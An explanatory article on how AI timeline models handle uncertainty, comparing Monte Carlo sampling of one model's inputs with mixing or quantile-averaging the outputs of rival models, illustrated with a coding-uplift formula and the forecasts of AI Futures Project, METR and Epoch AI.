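# Varying the inputs of one AI timeline model versus mixing the outputs of rival models

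## What can be uncertain in a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone?

An AI timeline model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about AI progress into a date for a stated milestone, such as the full automation of coding at an AI company. Some models have only a few inputs and others have dozens, but at their core most calculate how long AI will take to get from its current level to the level the milestone requires, given how fast that level is growing. The model's parameters are the inputs whose values the modeller has to supply. Its structure is which quantities appear in the equations and how they connect.

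In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use about the simplest timeline model possible. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. They measure progress by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026 and 20 at full automation, and that the part above 1 (the speed-up that AI adds) would double every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028.

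### Milestones and measures

Forecasters use two definitions of automated coding, and a date for one does not apply to the other. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, forecast when the Superhuman Coder (SC) would arrive. With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many copies of an SC as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include implementing experiments but not choosing them. The May 2028 calculation uses the Automated Coder (AC), which arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes SC as similar to AC but somewhat stronger.

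Two later milestones go beyond coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work.

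A modeller needs a scale to say how far away any of these milestones is. The most familiar is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times people on a set of software tasks, runs each AI on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). GPT-4's is about four minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR added new AIs to its chart until May 2026, when the series ended with Claude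 Mythos.

Effective compute is a more abstract scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the training compute actually used multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data, which reduce the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability. If a developer's methods are ten times as efficient as last year's and it runs the same chips for the same time, it has ten times the effective compute.

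Most timeline models belong to one of three families, or combine them:

- Brain-anchored compute models estimate from biology how much computation it takes to produce human-level intelligence, then work out when a training run of that size becomes affordable.
- Benchmark extrapolations continue a trend in test results, such as the time horizon, up to the level that the modeller thinks the milestone requires.
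- Models with feedback from automated AI research add a loop in which AI does part of the research and so speeds up its own improvement; *GATE* (2025), which also covers investment and economic growth, is one of them, and the AI Futures Project's own model, the AI Futures Model (AIFM), is another.

### Reading a range of dates

People who build AI timeline models are uncertain when a milestone will arrive, so they publish a probability distribution over dates instead of a single date like May 2028. They usually draw it as a probability density curve above a calendar, where the area under the curve between two dates is the chance that the milestone arrives between them. The area to the left of a date is the cumulative probability, the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile,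 where the cumulative probability is 10%, to the 90th, where it is 90%. The early and late tails are the stretches of low probability at either end of the curve.

For AC, Kokotajlo's August 2026 distribution had its 10th percentile in January 2027, its median in November 2027 and its 90th percentile in April 2030. Lifland's dates were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Lifland's interval is very lopsided. It reaches back two and a half years from the median and forward more than forty, because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today, while there are many ways for progress to stall. And a tenth of the probability still lies beyond 2070. (These forecasts are already out of date. By 10 November the group's forecasters all expected SAR, which is harder than AC, to arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress.)

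The same distribution can look rather different when reported as probabilities by given years than as the years at given percentiles. Epoch AI's review of the forecasts available around the start of 2023 lists both forms for Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors", the best-known brain-anchored model of when transformative AI will arrive. The cumulative probability is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 10th percentile is 2031, the median is 2052 and the 90th percentile is after 2100. The median alone doesn't show that the model puts more than a fifth of its probability after 2100.

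### Four sources of doubt

The most obvious source of uncertainty is the parameter values. In the uplift calculation, Kokotajlo took 1.04 as a rough lower bound on present uplift, from a METR study whose results METR thought were too low. An internal survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4. Using 4 in the same calculation moves the date from May 2028 to September 2027, and using 1.04 moves it to the spring of 2030. Growth rates are at least as uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

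The starting level is uncertain even when it has been measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set, but the upper confidence bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was still 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the rest. That gap is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic used. The required level was far more uncertain. Lifland's median for the time horizon that SC needs was 10 years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

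Then there is structure. Lifland and Jurkovic had to decide whether each doubling of the time horizon would take as long as the one before. Lifland gave 45% to steady exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% more. The choice matters a great deal. Their starting point was an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. At 2,000 working hours to the year, a horizon of 10 years is 80,000 times as long, which is a little over 16 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the whole climb takes about six years with steady doublings, three with shrinking ones and fourteen with lengthening ones. (This leaves out the rest of their model, including the speed-up from AI's own research.)

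A model's structure also affects how much a parameter matters. Suppose the required horizon is 1,200 years instead of 10. Under steady growth, the forecast date moves back by 31 months. Under superexponential growth, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it moves back by about four months, because the doubling times (4.5 months, then 4.05, and so on) add up to no more than 45 months however many there are. Uncertainty about the required horizon therefore matters much less to a forecaster who is sure of superexponential growth than to one who is sure of steady growth.

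Data can help forecasters choose between curve shapes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But this evidence covers only the past few years, and the disputed part of the curve is at task lengths no one has tested.

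Measuring AI progress also involves structural assumptions. METR's fitted curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AIs to fit a flexible curve instead, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. They did not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, but a modeller who counts doublings treats those two jumps as equal progress.

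Chance events are another source of uncertainty, and better equations for AI progress would not predict them. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast holds only if there is no large catastrophe such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a solar flare, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The forecasts of August 2026 likewise assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the group's earlier supplementary materials implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but that the forecasters had not thought much about them and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. As forecasts of when AC will arrive, rather than when it could, those intervals are too early by an amount that the forecasters did not try to estimate.

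The last source of uncertainty is coding error. Lifland and Jurkovic's program had to estimate how much AI would speed up research at points between the present and SC. If AI currently multiplied the pace of progress by 1.1 and would multiply it by 8.5 at SC, their intended formula, which interpolated only the part of the multiplier above 1, gave 1.87 for the halfway point. The code left out the step that subtracts 1 and adds it back, so it returned 3.06. The mistake shifted the model's median date for SC by about nine months. Varying the inputs would not have exposed it, because every run used the same faulty line. When the model's median was December 2028, Lifland's own was 2030, because he expected unknown limitations and mistakes to push the true date later.

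### Two ways to produce the range

A forecaster can turn these doubts into a distribution in two main ways. One is Monte Carlo propagation, in which the forecaster repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain parameters, runs the model on each draw and collects the dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does this with a model that has 8 parameters, compared with the AIFM's 33. In most of the 40 runs it plots, AI automates 99% of AI research and development by the early to mid 2030s. AI does not automate all of it in any run, and more runs would not change that, because the model's equations let automation approach 100% but never reach it. The AIFM's equations, by contrast, include a level of ability at which AI automates all coding.

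The alternative is a mixture, which is a weighted average of several models' distributions. For its review, Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how likely they thought it was that each one's assumptions and method were essentially right. Bio anchors, with its median of 2052, received half the weight. The mixture had a median of 2089 and a 90th percentile in the year 3022, since three of the other models put most of their probability after 2100. A mixture like this captures disagreement about model structure that varying the inputs of bio anchors alone would miss, but it also depends on which models the staff included. Epoch AI warned that the result was sensitive to the weights, and even more to the method of averaging.

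Published forecasts often combine the two and then adjust the result by judgment to produce an all-things-considered forecast. In August 2026 each AI Futures Project forecaster weighted three versions of the AIFM, which set the requirement for AC from coding uplift, time horizon or company revenue. Halstead thought the resulting probabilities of AC, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%.

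Readers therefore need to know how a forecaster produced a range of dates. In April 2025, Lifland published three 80% intervals for SC. The model that extrapolated time horizons gave 2025 to 2039. A second model, which started from an AI research benchmark and added time for the remaining gaps, gave 2025 to some time after 2050. His all-things-considered forecast ran from 2026 to some time after 2050. A reader who saw only the first interval would have put a 10% chance on SC arriving after 2039, while Lifland put more than 10% on it arriving after 2050.

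## How does Monte Carlo sampling turn uncertain inputs into a range of dates?

Monte Carlo propagation needs a model that gives one date for each set of inputs. Kokotajlo's uplift calculation is a good one to learn on, because it has only three inputs and fits on one line:

T = D × log₂((U\* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

T is the number of months until AC arrives. U₀ is coding uplift today, U\* is coding uplift when AC arrives, and D is the number of months it takes for the part of uplift above 1 to double. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. With Kokotajlo's medians (U₀ = 2, D = 5, U\* = 20), T is 21.2 months, counted from mid-August 2026.

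All three medians rely partly on judgment. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 1.25 in one survey and at 4 in another seven months later, which implies that the part above 1 doubled about every two months. Staff probably overestimate their own speed-up, but if they exaggerate the part above 1 by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time is still correct. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the AI in the later survey was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to five, deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower. For the required uplift, the full AIFM gives a median of 32. The forecasters lowered it to 20 because the AIFM doesn't include the option of using AIs for coding tasks that they do less efficiently than people.

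Present uplift is the most disputed of the three. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (July 2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Since coding is only part of a researcher's job, a researcher uplift of 2 would suggest a coding uplift above 2.

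### Changing one input at a time

The simplest way to see how much these doubts matter is to change one input and hold the others at their medians.

| Input changed | New value | Months until AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 |
| Present uplift (U₀) | 4 | 13 |
| Present uplift (U₀) | 1.2 | 33 |
| Present uplift (U₀) | 1.04 | 44 |
| Doubling time (D) | 3 months | 13 |
| Doubling time (D) | 8.3 months | 35 |
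| Required uplift (U\*) | 10 | 16 |
| Required uplift (U\*) | 40 | 26 |

The required uplift matters least. It appears in a logarithm, so quadrupling it from 10 to 40 adds only about two doublings. Present uplift appears in the same logarithm but matters far more when it is close to 1. METR measured a range from 1.04 to 1.2. Engineers would struggle to notice that difference, but the part above 1 is five times smaller at 1.04 than at 1.2, and growing it fivefold takes almost a year.

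A table like this doesn't show how likely any of the dates are. Setting every input to its early value, and then every input to its late one, doesn't give an 80% interval either. With D = 3 and U\* = 10 the formula gives 9.5 months, and with D = 8.3 and U\* = 40 it gives 44. If each early value has a 10% chance of being too high and the two errors are unrelated, the chance that both are too high is only 1%, so 9.5 months is much too extreme for a 10th percentile.

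METR's simpler timelines model includes a version of this test that avoids holding the other parameters fixed. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, set one parameter to a series of values, sampled all the others at each value, and plotted the median year of 99% automation. Two parameters delayed that year the most: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how slowly automation rises as AI gets more capable. The other parameters had modest effects.

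### Sampling all the inputs together

A forecaster who wants probabilities has to let the inputs vary together. The procedure is the same whether the model has three inputs or 33:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each uncertain input.
2. Decide how the inputs are correlated, meaning whether a high value of one makes a high value of another more likely.
3. Draw one value of each input at random.
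4. Run the model on those values and record the date.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Sort the dates and read off the percentiles. With 100,000 rollouts, the 10,000th date is the 10th percentile and the 50,000th is the median.

Model A applies this to the uplift formula, with an 80% interval of 3 to 8.3 months for D and 10 to 40 for U\*, and with U₀ fixed at 2. These intervals are illustrative, not Kokotajlo's own. The two inputs are independent, and each is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal input is as likely to be at least twice its median as to be at most half of it. Its median is the geometric mean of the ends of the interval, which is 5 months for D and 20 for U\*.

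One draw might be D = 6.5 and U\* = 14. That takes 3.7 doublings and 24 months, so the rollout ends in August 2028. Another might be D = 3.8 and U\* = 27, which takes 4.7 doublings and 18 months, so the rollout ends in February 2028. Over many draws, the 10th percentile is about 12 months (August 2027), the median about 21 months (May 2028) and the 90th percentile about 37 months (September 2029).

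The random draws add no information about AI. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide to Monte Carlo methods from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains that a model and the distributions of its inputs determine a single output distribution. In principle, someone could use calculus to work out Model A's percentiles without drawing any samples. Sampling is a convenient way to approximate the distribution that the forecaster fixed by choosing the equation and the inputs.

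### The long right tail and the shifting median

Model A's 10th percentile is 9 months before its median, and its 90th percentile is 16 months after. Most of this lopsidedness comes from multiplication. Multiplying the median doubling time by 1.66 turns 21 months into 35, adding 14 months, while dividing it by 1.66 turns 21 months into 13, removing only 8. Both doubling times are equally likely. When a model multiplies several uncertain factors, a few rollouts draw high values for most of them and end very late. Rollouts that draw low values can't end equally far on the early side, because the time remaining can't fall below zero. The late rollouts also pull up the average, which is 23 months in Model A.

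When two or more inputs are uncertain, the median date usually differs from the date the model gives with every input at its median. The two dates match when only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction. Model A's median is 20.8 months, compared with 21.2 for the run at median inputs. The gap is tiny because only U\* produces it. Lowering U\* to 10 divides the number of doublings by 1.34, whereas raising it to 40 multiplies the number by 1.24, so errors toward early dates are slightly larger in proportion than errors toward late ones.

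The difference can be much bigger when a model adds skewed inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic's second model sums seven gaps between an AI that has mastered RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and an SC. Lifland's median for learning to work without external feedback was 6 months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months. His median for becoming fast and cheap enough was 6.9 months, with an interval of 1 to 48. These medians add up to 12.9 months, but the median of the total is about 19 months when the two inputs are drawn independently from their lognormal distributions. The total's median is higher because a very low draw can take at most 6 or 7 months off the total, while a very high one can add years.

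### When the inputs are related

Lifland and Jurkovic gave their gaps a positive correlation, on the grounds that if one capability turns out to be hard to achieve, the others probably will too. This widens the distribution of the sum, because long gaps are less likely to be offset by short ones. For seven gaps that each have a standard deviation of 6 months, the standard deviation of the sum is 16 months if the gaps are independent and 42 months if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation also affects the median. If Lifland's two gaps above were perfectly correlated, a rollout with the median value for one would also have the median value for the other, and the median total would go back down to 12.9 months.

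A product behaves similarly, since taking logarithms turns it into a sum. With a correlation of +0.7 between the logarithms of D and U\*, Model A's 80% interval widens from 12–37 months to 10–42 months. With a correlation of −0.7, it narrows to 14–30 months. A forecaster could argue for either sign. The correlation could be positive if coding includes many tasks that AI masters late, because uplift might then grow slowly and need to get very high before a company would give up its engineers. It could be negative if survey respondents use a generous idea of "speed-up", because reported uplift would then double quickly, but full automation would correspond to a larger reported number.

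Data can rule out some combinations of inputs. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) studied models of biological networks, including one with 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points, and found that they were over a thousand times more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others. Fitting all the parameters to data at once constrains the sensitive combinations and leaves the others uncertain, so the predictions can be narrow even when hardly any single parameter is well known. Measuring each parameter separately gives unrelated errors, which make the sensitive combinations uncertain and the predictions wide unless the measurements are very precise.

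Timeline models are closer to the second case. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the AIFM, says that only some of the model's parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's simpler model draws its basic inputs independently, each from a triangular distribution. In the AIFM, changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. In a comment under METR's post, Kwa argued that data on past uplift should already rule out some of the AIFM's late dates. Kwa supposed that AI had automated at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. If automation kept following an S-shaped curve at that rate, it would reach 95% at a time horizon of 14 years. The AIFM's median time horizon requirement for AC was 125 years, so its latest dates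 would be hard to reconcile with the recent past.

One of the AIFM's developers replied that there was very little evidence about present uplift, or about whether the curve has that shape. That seems a fair objection to the particular numbers, which Kwa called guesses, but it doesn't affect the general point that a forecaster who draws each input separately will include combinations that could not have produced what happened in the past few years.

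Taking account of the past can also widen the range. Suppose a forecaster knew that uplift was exactly 1.25 a year ago but was unsure whether it was now 1.5 or 3. With a fixed doubling time of six months and a required uplift of 20, AC would be 31 or 19 months away. But the known starting point also ties the doubling time to present uplift. If uplift is now 1.5, the part above 1 has doubled once in a year, so the doubling time is 12 months and AC is 63 months away. If uplift is now 3, that part has doubled three times, so the doubling time is 4 months and AC is 13 months away. Faster past growth means both that uplift has less far to rise and that it is rising more quickly, so treating the two inputs as independent would make the interval too narrow.

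### What the draws leave out

Any input that the forecaster fixes at a single value adds nothing to the range. Model A fixes present uplift. Giving it an 80% interval too, from 1.33 to 4, widens the overall interval from 12–37 months to about 9–39. The increase is modest because independent errors partly cancel. Lifland and Jurkovic's first model fixed the current time horizon at 15 minutes. Their second fixed the success rate that an SC needs at 80%. They called this rate highly uncertain but fixed it for simplicity, reasoning that changing it would be equivalent to changing the required horizon. Fixing an input can also move the median. When Lifland revised the models in May 2025 and began to sample the share of AI progress that comes from software, the first model's median became three months later.

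A range of dates can leave out most of the forecaster's uncertainty. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores on RE-Bench and varied only the highest score the curve could reach. The resulting 80% interval for when AI would master the benchmark reflected only uncertainty about that maximum, and they warned that it did not represent what they believed. That interval put the date in 2026, while Lifland's own 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

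The equations stay fixed as well. Every rollout of Model A assumes a constant doubling time. In the full AIFM, the doubling time gets shorter as AC approaches, and the growth of effective compute changes with automation, the supply of researchers and investment in chips. But the AIFM also has fixed assumptions, such as that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Halstead raised the possibility that AI's judgment and alignment could improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit uplift. Sampling the AIFM's 33 parameters would not produce that slowdown unless its equations allowed for it.

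More draws reduce random error. The random error in an estimated average shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of draws, and the error in a percentile shrinks at roughly the same rate. Model A's median would typically be off by almost two months with 40 draws, about five days with 5,000, and about one day with 100,000. The 90th percentile is noisier because fewer draws land near it, but with 100,000 draws it would still be within a few days. OIML recommends at least 10,000 draws divided by the probability outside the interval, which is 50,000 draws for an 80% interval. Wider distributions need more draws for the same precision. For example, Lifland ran 5,000 simulations to measure the effect of each revision in May 2025, and the results were still uncertain by a month or two.

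Sampling doesn't make the equation more accurate. If each doubling really took 10% less time than the one before, the run at median inputs would take 18 months instead of 21, but Model A's median would still settle at 20.8 months after a million draws. The guide's other method for choosing the number of draws, adding batches until the results stop changing, tests only whether the sample is large enough. In December 2025 the AIFM, with Lifland's inputs, gave a median for AC of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. To account for the remaining error, Lifland used judgment to move these to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

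## What does mixing models' outputs do, and when is it the same calculation?

Lifland allowed for the AIFM's flaws by moving its percentiles by hand. A forecaster who has a rival model with different equations can instead combine the two models' distributions in a mixture. For any number of models, the formula is

p(T) = Σ wₖ pₖ(T)

Here pₖ(T) is the probability density that model k gives for AC arriving after T months, wₖ is that model's weight, and the sum runs over all the models. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Forecasters usually set each weight to the probability that the model's assumptions are right.

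Model A, the uplift formula with two uncertain inputs, gave a median of 21 months and an 80% interval of 12 to 37 months. Model B is an imaginary rival with different equations and a lognormal distribution, with a median of 84 months (August 2033) and an 80% interval of 44 to 159 months. A mixture takes a weighted average of the models' cumulative probabilities, just as it does of their densities. The chance that AC arrives within 48 months is 97% in Model A and 13% in Model B, so it is 55% in an equal mixture.

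A forecaster who has only the rollouts can build the mixture by sampling:

1. Pick a model at random, choosing model k with probability wₖ.
2. Draw one of that model's rollouts at random and record its date.
3. Repeat many times, then sort the dates and read off the percentiles.

Pooling 50,000 rollouts from each model gives the same result as mixing their outputs with equal weights. Pooling all available rollouts weights each model by how many times it was run. If Model A had 100,000 rollouts and Model B had 10,000, Model A would get 91% of the weight.

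The equal mixture has its 10th percentile at about 14 months (October 2027), its median at 40 months (December 2029) and its 90th percentile at 128 months (April 2037). Model B gives almost no chance of AC within 14 months, so the mixture's 10th percentile is Model A's 20th. Similarly, its 90th percentile is Model B's 80th. The median falls at a date that is late for Model A and early for Model B, so it is very sensitive to the weights. It is 31 months if Model A has 60% of the weight and 53 if it has 40%, while the 10th percentile moves by only about two months.

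The shape of the mixture's density curve depends on the time axis. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of the wait has the same width, the curve peaks near 21 months and again near 84, with a dip at a little over 40. On a linear axis, it has one peak at about 17 months and is almost level from 50 to 70 months. Model B's 80% interval spans 115 months and Model A's spans 25, so Model B's probability per month is low everywhere, and Model A's tail fills in the dip. A reader who sees only the linear plot could easily miss that the forecast combines two models that disagree.

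### The model's identity as one more input

A single program could produce the same mixture by ordinary Monte Carlo propagation, with the model's identity as an extra input that takes the value A or B with equal probability. Each rollout would draw that input, then draw the chosen model's parameters and run its equations.

Statisticians have long treated mixtures this way. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describes Bayesian model averaging, a form of mixing in which the weights are the models' probabilities given the data, as treating the model's index as an unknown just like the parameters. Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, write it as a hierarchy that draws a model, then its parameters, then the outcome. In symbols, with θ standing for all the parameters of model k,

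p(T) = Σ wₖ ∫ p(T | θ, k) p(θ | k) dθ

The integral averages over one model's parameters, which is what sampling its inputs does. The sum then averages over models.

Timeline forecasters already include structural choices in their rollouts. Lifland's 45%, 45% and 10% for the three shapes of the time-horizon trend are mixture weights. Drawing a shape at the start of each rollout gives the same distribution as building three separate models and mixing them in those proportions, as long as the other inputs have the same distributions in both. Halstead did something similar in August 2026 when forecasting how long AI would take to get from AC to TED-AI. The AIFM leaves out the automation of hardware research, which would shorten that period. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead gave each rollout a maximum length for the period, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years,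 ten years and no limit. This makes the forecast an equal mixture of four models.

Sometimes the forecaster doesn't need the extra input. Model A's own formula comes very close to Model B's distribution if the doubling time has a median of about 20 months and an 80% interval of 11 to 36. So a forecaster could draw the doubling time from Model A's original distribution half the time and from this slower one the other half, and get almost exactly the mixture's 14, 40 and 128 months. In 1995 the statistician Draper proposed a more general version of this approach, which *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) describes as starting with one structure and expanding it in directions that the context suggests.

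So the two approaches agree when one model's parameter space includes settings that reproduce its rivals, and the forecaster gives those settings the same probability that the mixture gives the rivals. The second condition is easy to overlook. Model A's equation allows a doubling time of 20 months, but its 80% interval for that input ends at 8.3 months, so its rollouts hardly ever behave like Model B's.

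Two models can give the same dates for different reasons. In the widened Model A, a late date means uplift is growing slowly now. Model B's equations might instead have uplift growing quickly for years and then stalling, so a forecaster who measured uplift next year would draw different conclusions from the two models.

### When the parameters can't reach the rival

Changing one model's parameters can't always reproduce a rival model. In METR's simpler timelines model, unlike in the AIFM, automation never reaches 100%. The simpler model also treats research taste (judgment about which experiments are worth running) and software engineering as one skill, while the AIFM has separate parameters for them. No setting of the METR model's 8 parameters would turn its equations into the AIFM's. Sampling those parameters more widely would produce earlier and later dates, and some might happen to match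 the AIFM's, but a forecaster who wanted the AIFM's mechanism in the distribution would have to add the AIFM itself.

These two models also have headline dates for different milestones, 99% automation of AI research and development for METR's and AC for the AIFM. The mixture formula requires T to mean the same thing in every component. Otherwise, half of the rollouts record the date of one event and half the date of the other, and the 50th percentile isn't the median date of either event. The forecaster has to convert both models to one milestone before mixing, and that conversion is uncertain too.

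Assumptions about policy cause the same problem less visibly. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. If a rival model allows for the chance of a government slowdown, mixing the two would make one weight represent both the forecaster's trust in the rival's equations and the probability of a slowdown. A forecaster who trusted the equations but thought a slowdown unlikely could not express both views in that weight. It is better to give the slowdown its own probability and mix the models' dates separately for the cases with and without a slowdown.

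### How much of the spread is disagreement?

A mixture's distribution is wide for two reasons: each component has its own spread, and the components have different centres. The law of total variance separates the two. Let X be the logarithm of the time until AC. Let μₖ and σₖ² be the mean and variance of X in model k, and let μ be the weighted average of the means. For a rollout from model k, the average squared distance from the overall centre μ is

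E[(X − μ)² | k] = σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²

This holds because the rollout's distance from μ is its distance from μₖ plus the fixed distance from μₖ to μ, and the cross term averages to zero. Taking the weighted average over all the models gives

Var(X) = Σ wₖ σₖ² + Σ wₖ (μₖ − μ)²

The first sum is the within-model variance and the second is the between-model variance.

In natural logarithms, Model A has a mean of 3.03 and a variance of 0.20, and Model B has a mean of 4.43 and a variance of 0.25. The within-model variance is the average of the two variances, or about 0.23. The overall mean is 3.73, which is 0.70 from each model's mean, so the between-model variance is 0.70², or 0.49. The total variance is 0.72, and about 68% of it comes from disagreement between the models.

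That percentage depends on the scale. The between-model share falls to about 49% when variance is measured in months instead of log-months, because Model B's long right tail makes its own variance very large. Logarithms suit waiting times better, since they treat overestimating and underestimating by a factor of two as equal errors, but anyone who quotes such a share should say which scale it uses.

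Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a small between-model term means it hardly matters which model a forecaster uses. In the A–B mixture it matters a great deal. Finding out which model is right would remove, on average, 68% of the variance in log time. Finding out the exact values of both models' inputs, but not which model is right, would remove only about 16%, assuming the two sets of inputs are unrelated. Each model would then give a single date, but the two dates would usually still be far apart. (The 16% is not the 32% left over from the first split because the split depends on what the forecaster learns first, as Chaudhuri and colleagues show for hierarchies in general.)

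The formula extends to more than two levels. Draper's 1995 analysis of oil prices ran 10 economic models in each of 12 economic scenarios. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) reworks the example and splits Draper's total variance of 895 into 354 between scenarios, 363 between models within a scenario and 178 within the models. A timeline forecaster unsure about both policy and equations could split the variance the same way, with policies in place of the economic scenarios.

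### Averaging dates instead of probabilities

Published forecasts often give only a few percentiles. Averaging those percentiles across forecasts is called quantile averaging, and it produces a different distribution from the mixture. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains the difference using cumulative curves. A mixture averages the curves vertically, taking the average probability at each date, while quantile averaging works horizontally, taking the average date at each probability. With full sets of rollouts, quantile averaging means sorting both lists and averaging the earliest date in one with the earliest in the other, then the second earliest with the second earliest, and so on.

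| Months until AC | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 21 | 37 | 23 |
| Model B | 44 | 84 | 159 | 95 |
| Equal mixture | 14 | 40 | 128 | 59 |
| Quantile average | 28 | 52 | 98 | 59 |

The quantile average has a much narrower interval, 70 months against 114. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that the two methods always give the same mean, but the quantile average has the lower variance. For Models A and B, the standard deviation is about 51 months for the mixture and 31 for the quantile average. The quantile average also tends to have one peak where the mixture may have several. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bell curves. As the weight shifts from one curve to the other, the mixture's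 first peak shrinks and its second grows, while the quantile average keeps a single peak that moves from the first curve's position to the second's.

The quantile average is narrower because its width doesn't depend on how far apart the models are. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that its variance doesn't depend on the components' means. If every date in Model B were ten years later, the quantile average's 80% interval would move from 28–98 months to 88–158 months and stay 70 months wide, while the mixture's interval would widen from 14–128 months to 14–248 months. This makes quantile averaging seriously flawed for a forecaster who wants the range to reflect disagreement between models.

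The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared mixing with quantile averaging on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better, both where the mixture was overconfident and where it was underconfident. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that mixing tends to increase spread, so if each component is already about as wide as it should be, the mixture may overstate the uncertainty.

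Cooke reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 49 studies in which experts gave ranges for quantities whose true values the researchers knew. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the quantile average as inaccurate in 28 of the studies, and the equal mixture in only 2. The results may differ because economists forecasting next year's inflation disagree little compared with the width of their ranges, so ignoring their disagreement does little harm. Rival timeline models can be as far apart as Models A and B, so Cooke's result seems the better guide here, although neither result comes from forecasts made decades ahead.

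### Errors that every component shares

A mixture covers only the ways in which its components differ. Suppose Models A and B both rely on the same estimate of how fast companies can add computing power, and that estimate is so optimistic that every wait should be 20% longer. The correct percentiles would be 17, 48 and 154 months instead of 14, 40 and 128, and changing the weights would not correct the mistake for both models. Both terms in the law of total variance would also stay the same, because the error shifts each model's mean log time and the overall mean by the same amount. To account for such an error, the forecaster has to make the shared input uncertain inside every component, which widens each component and therefore the mixture.

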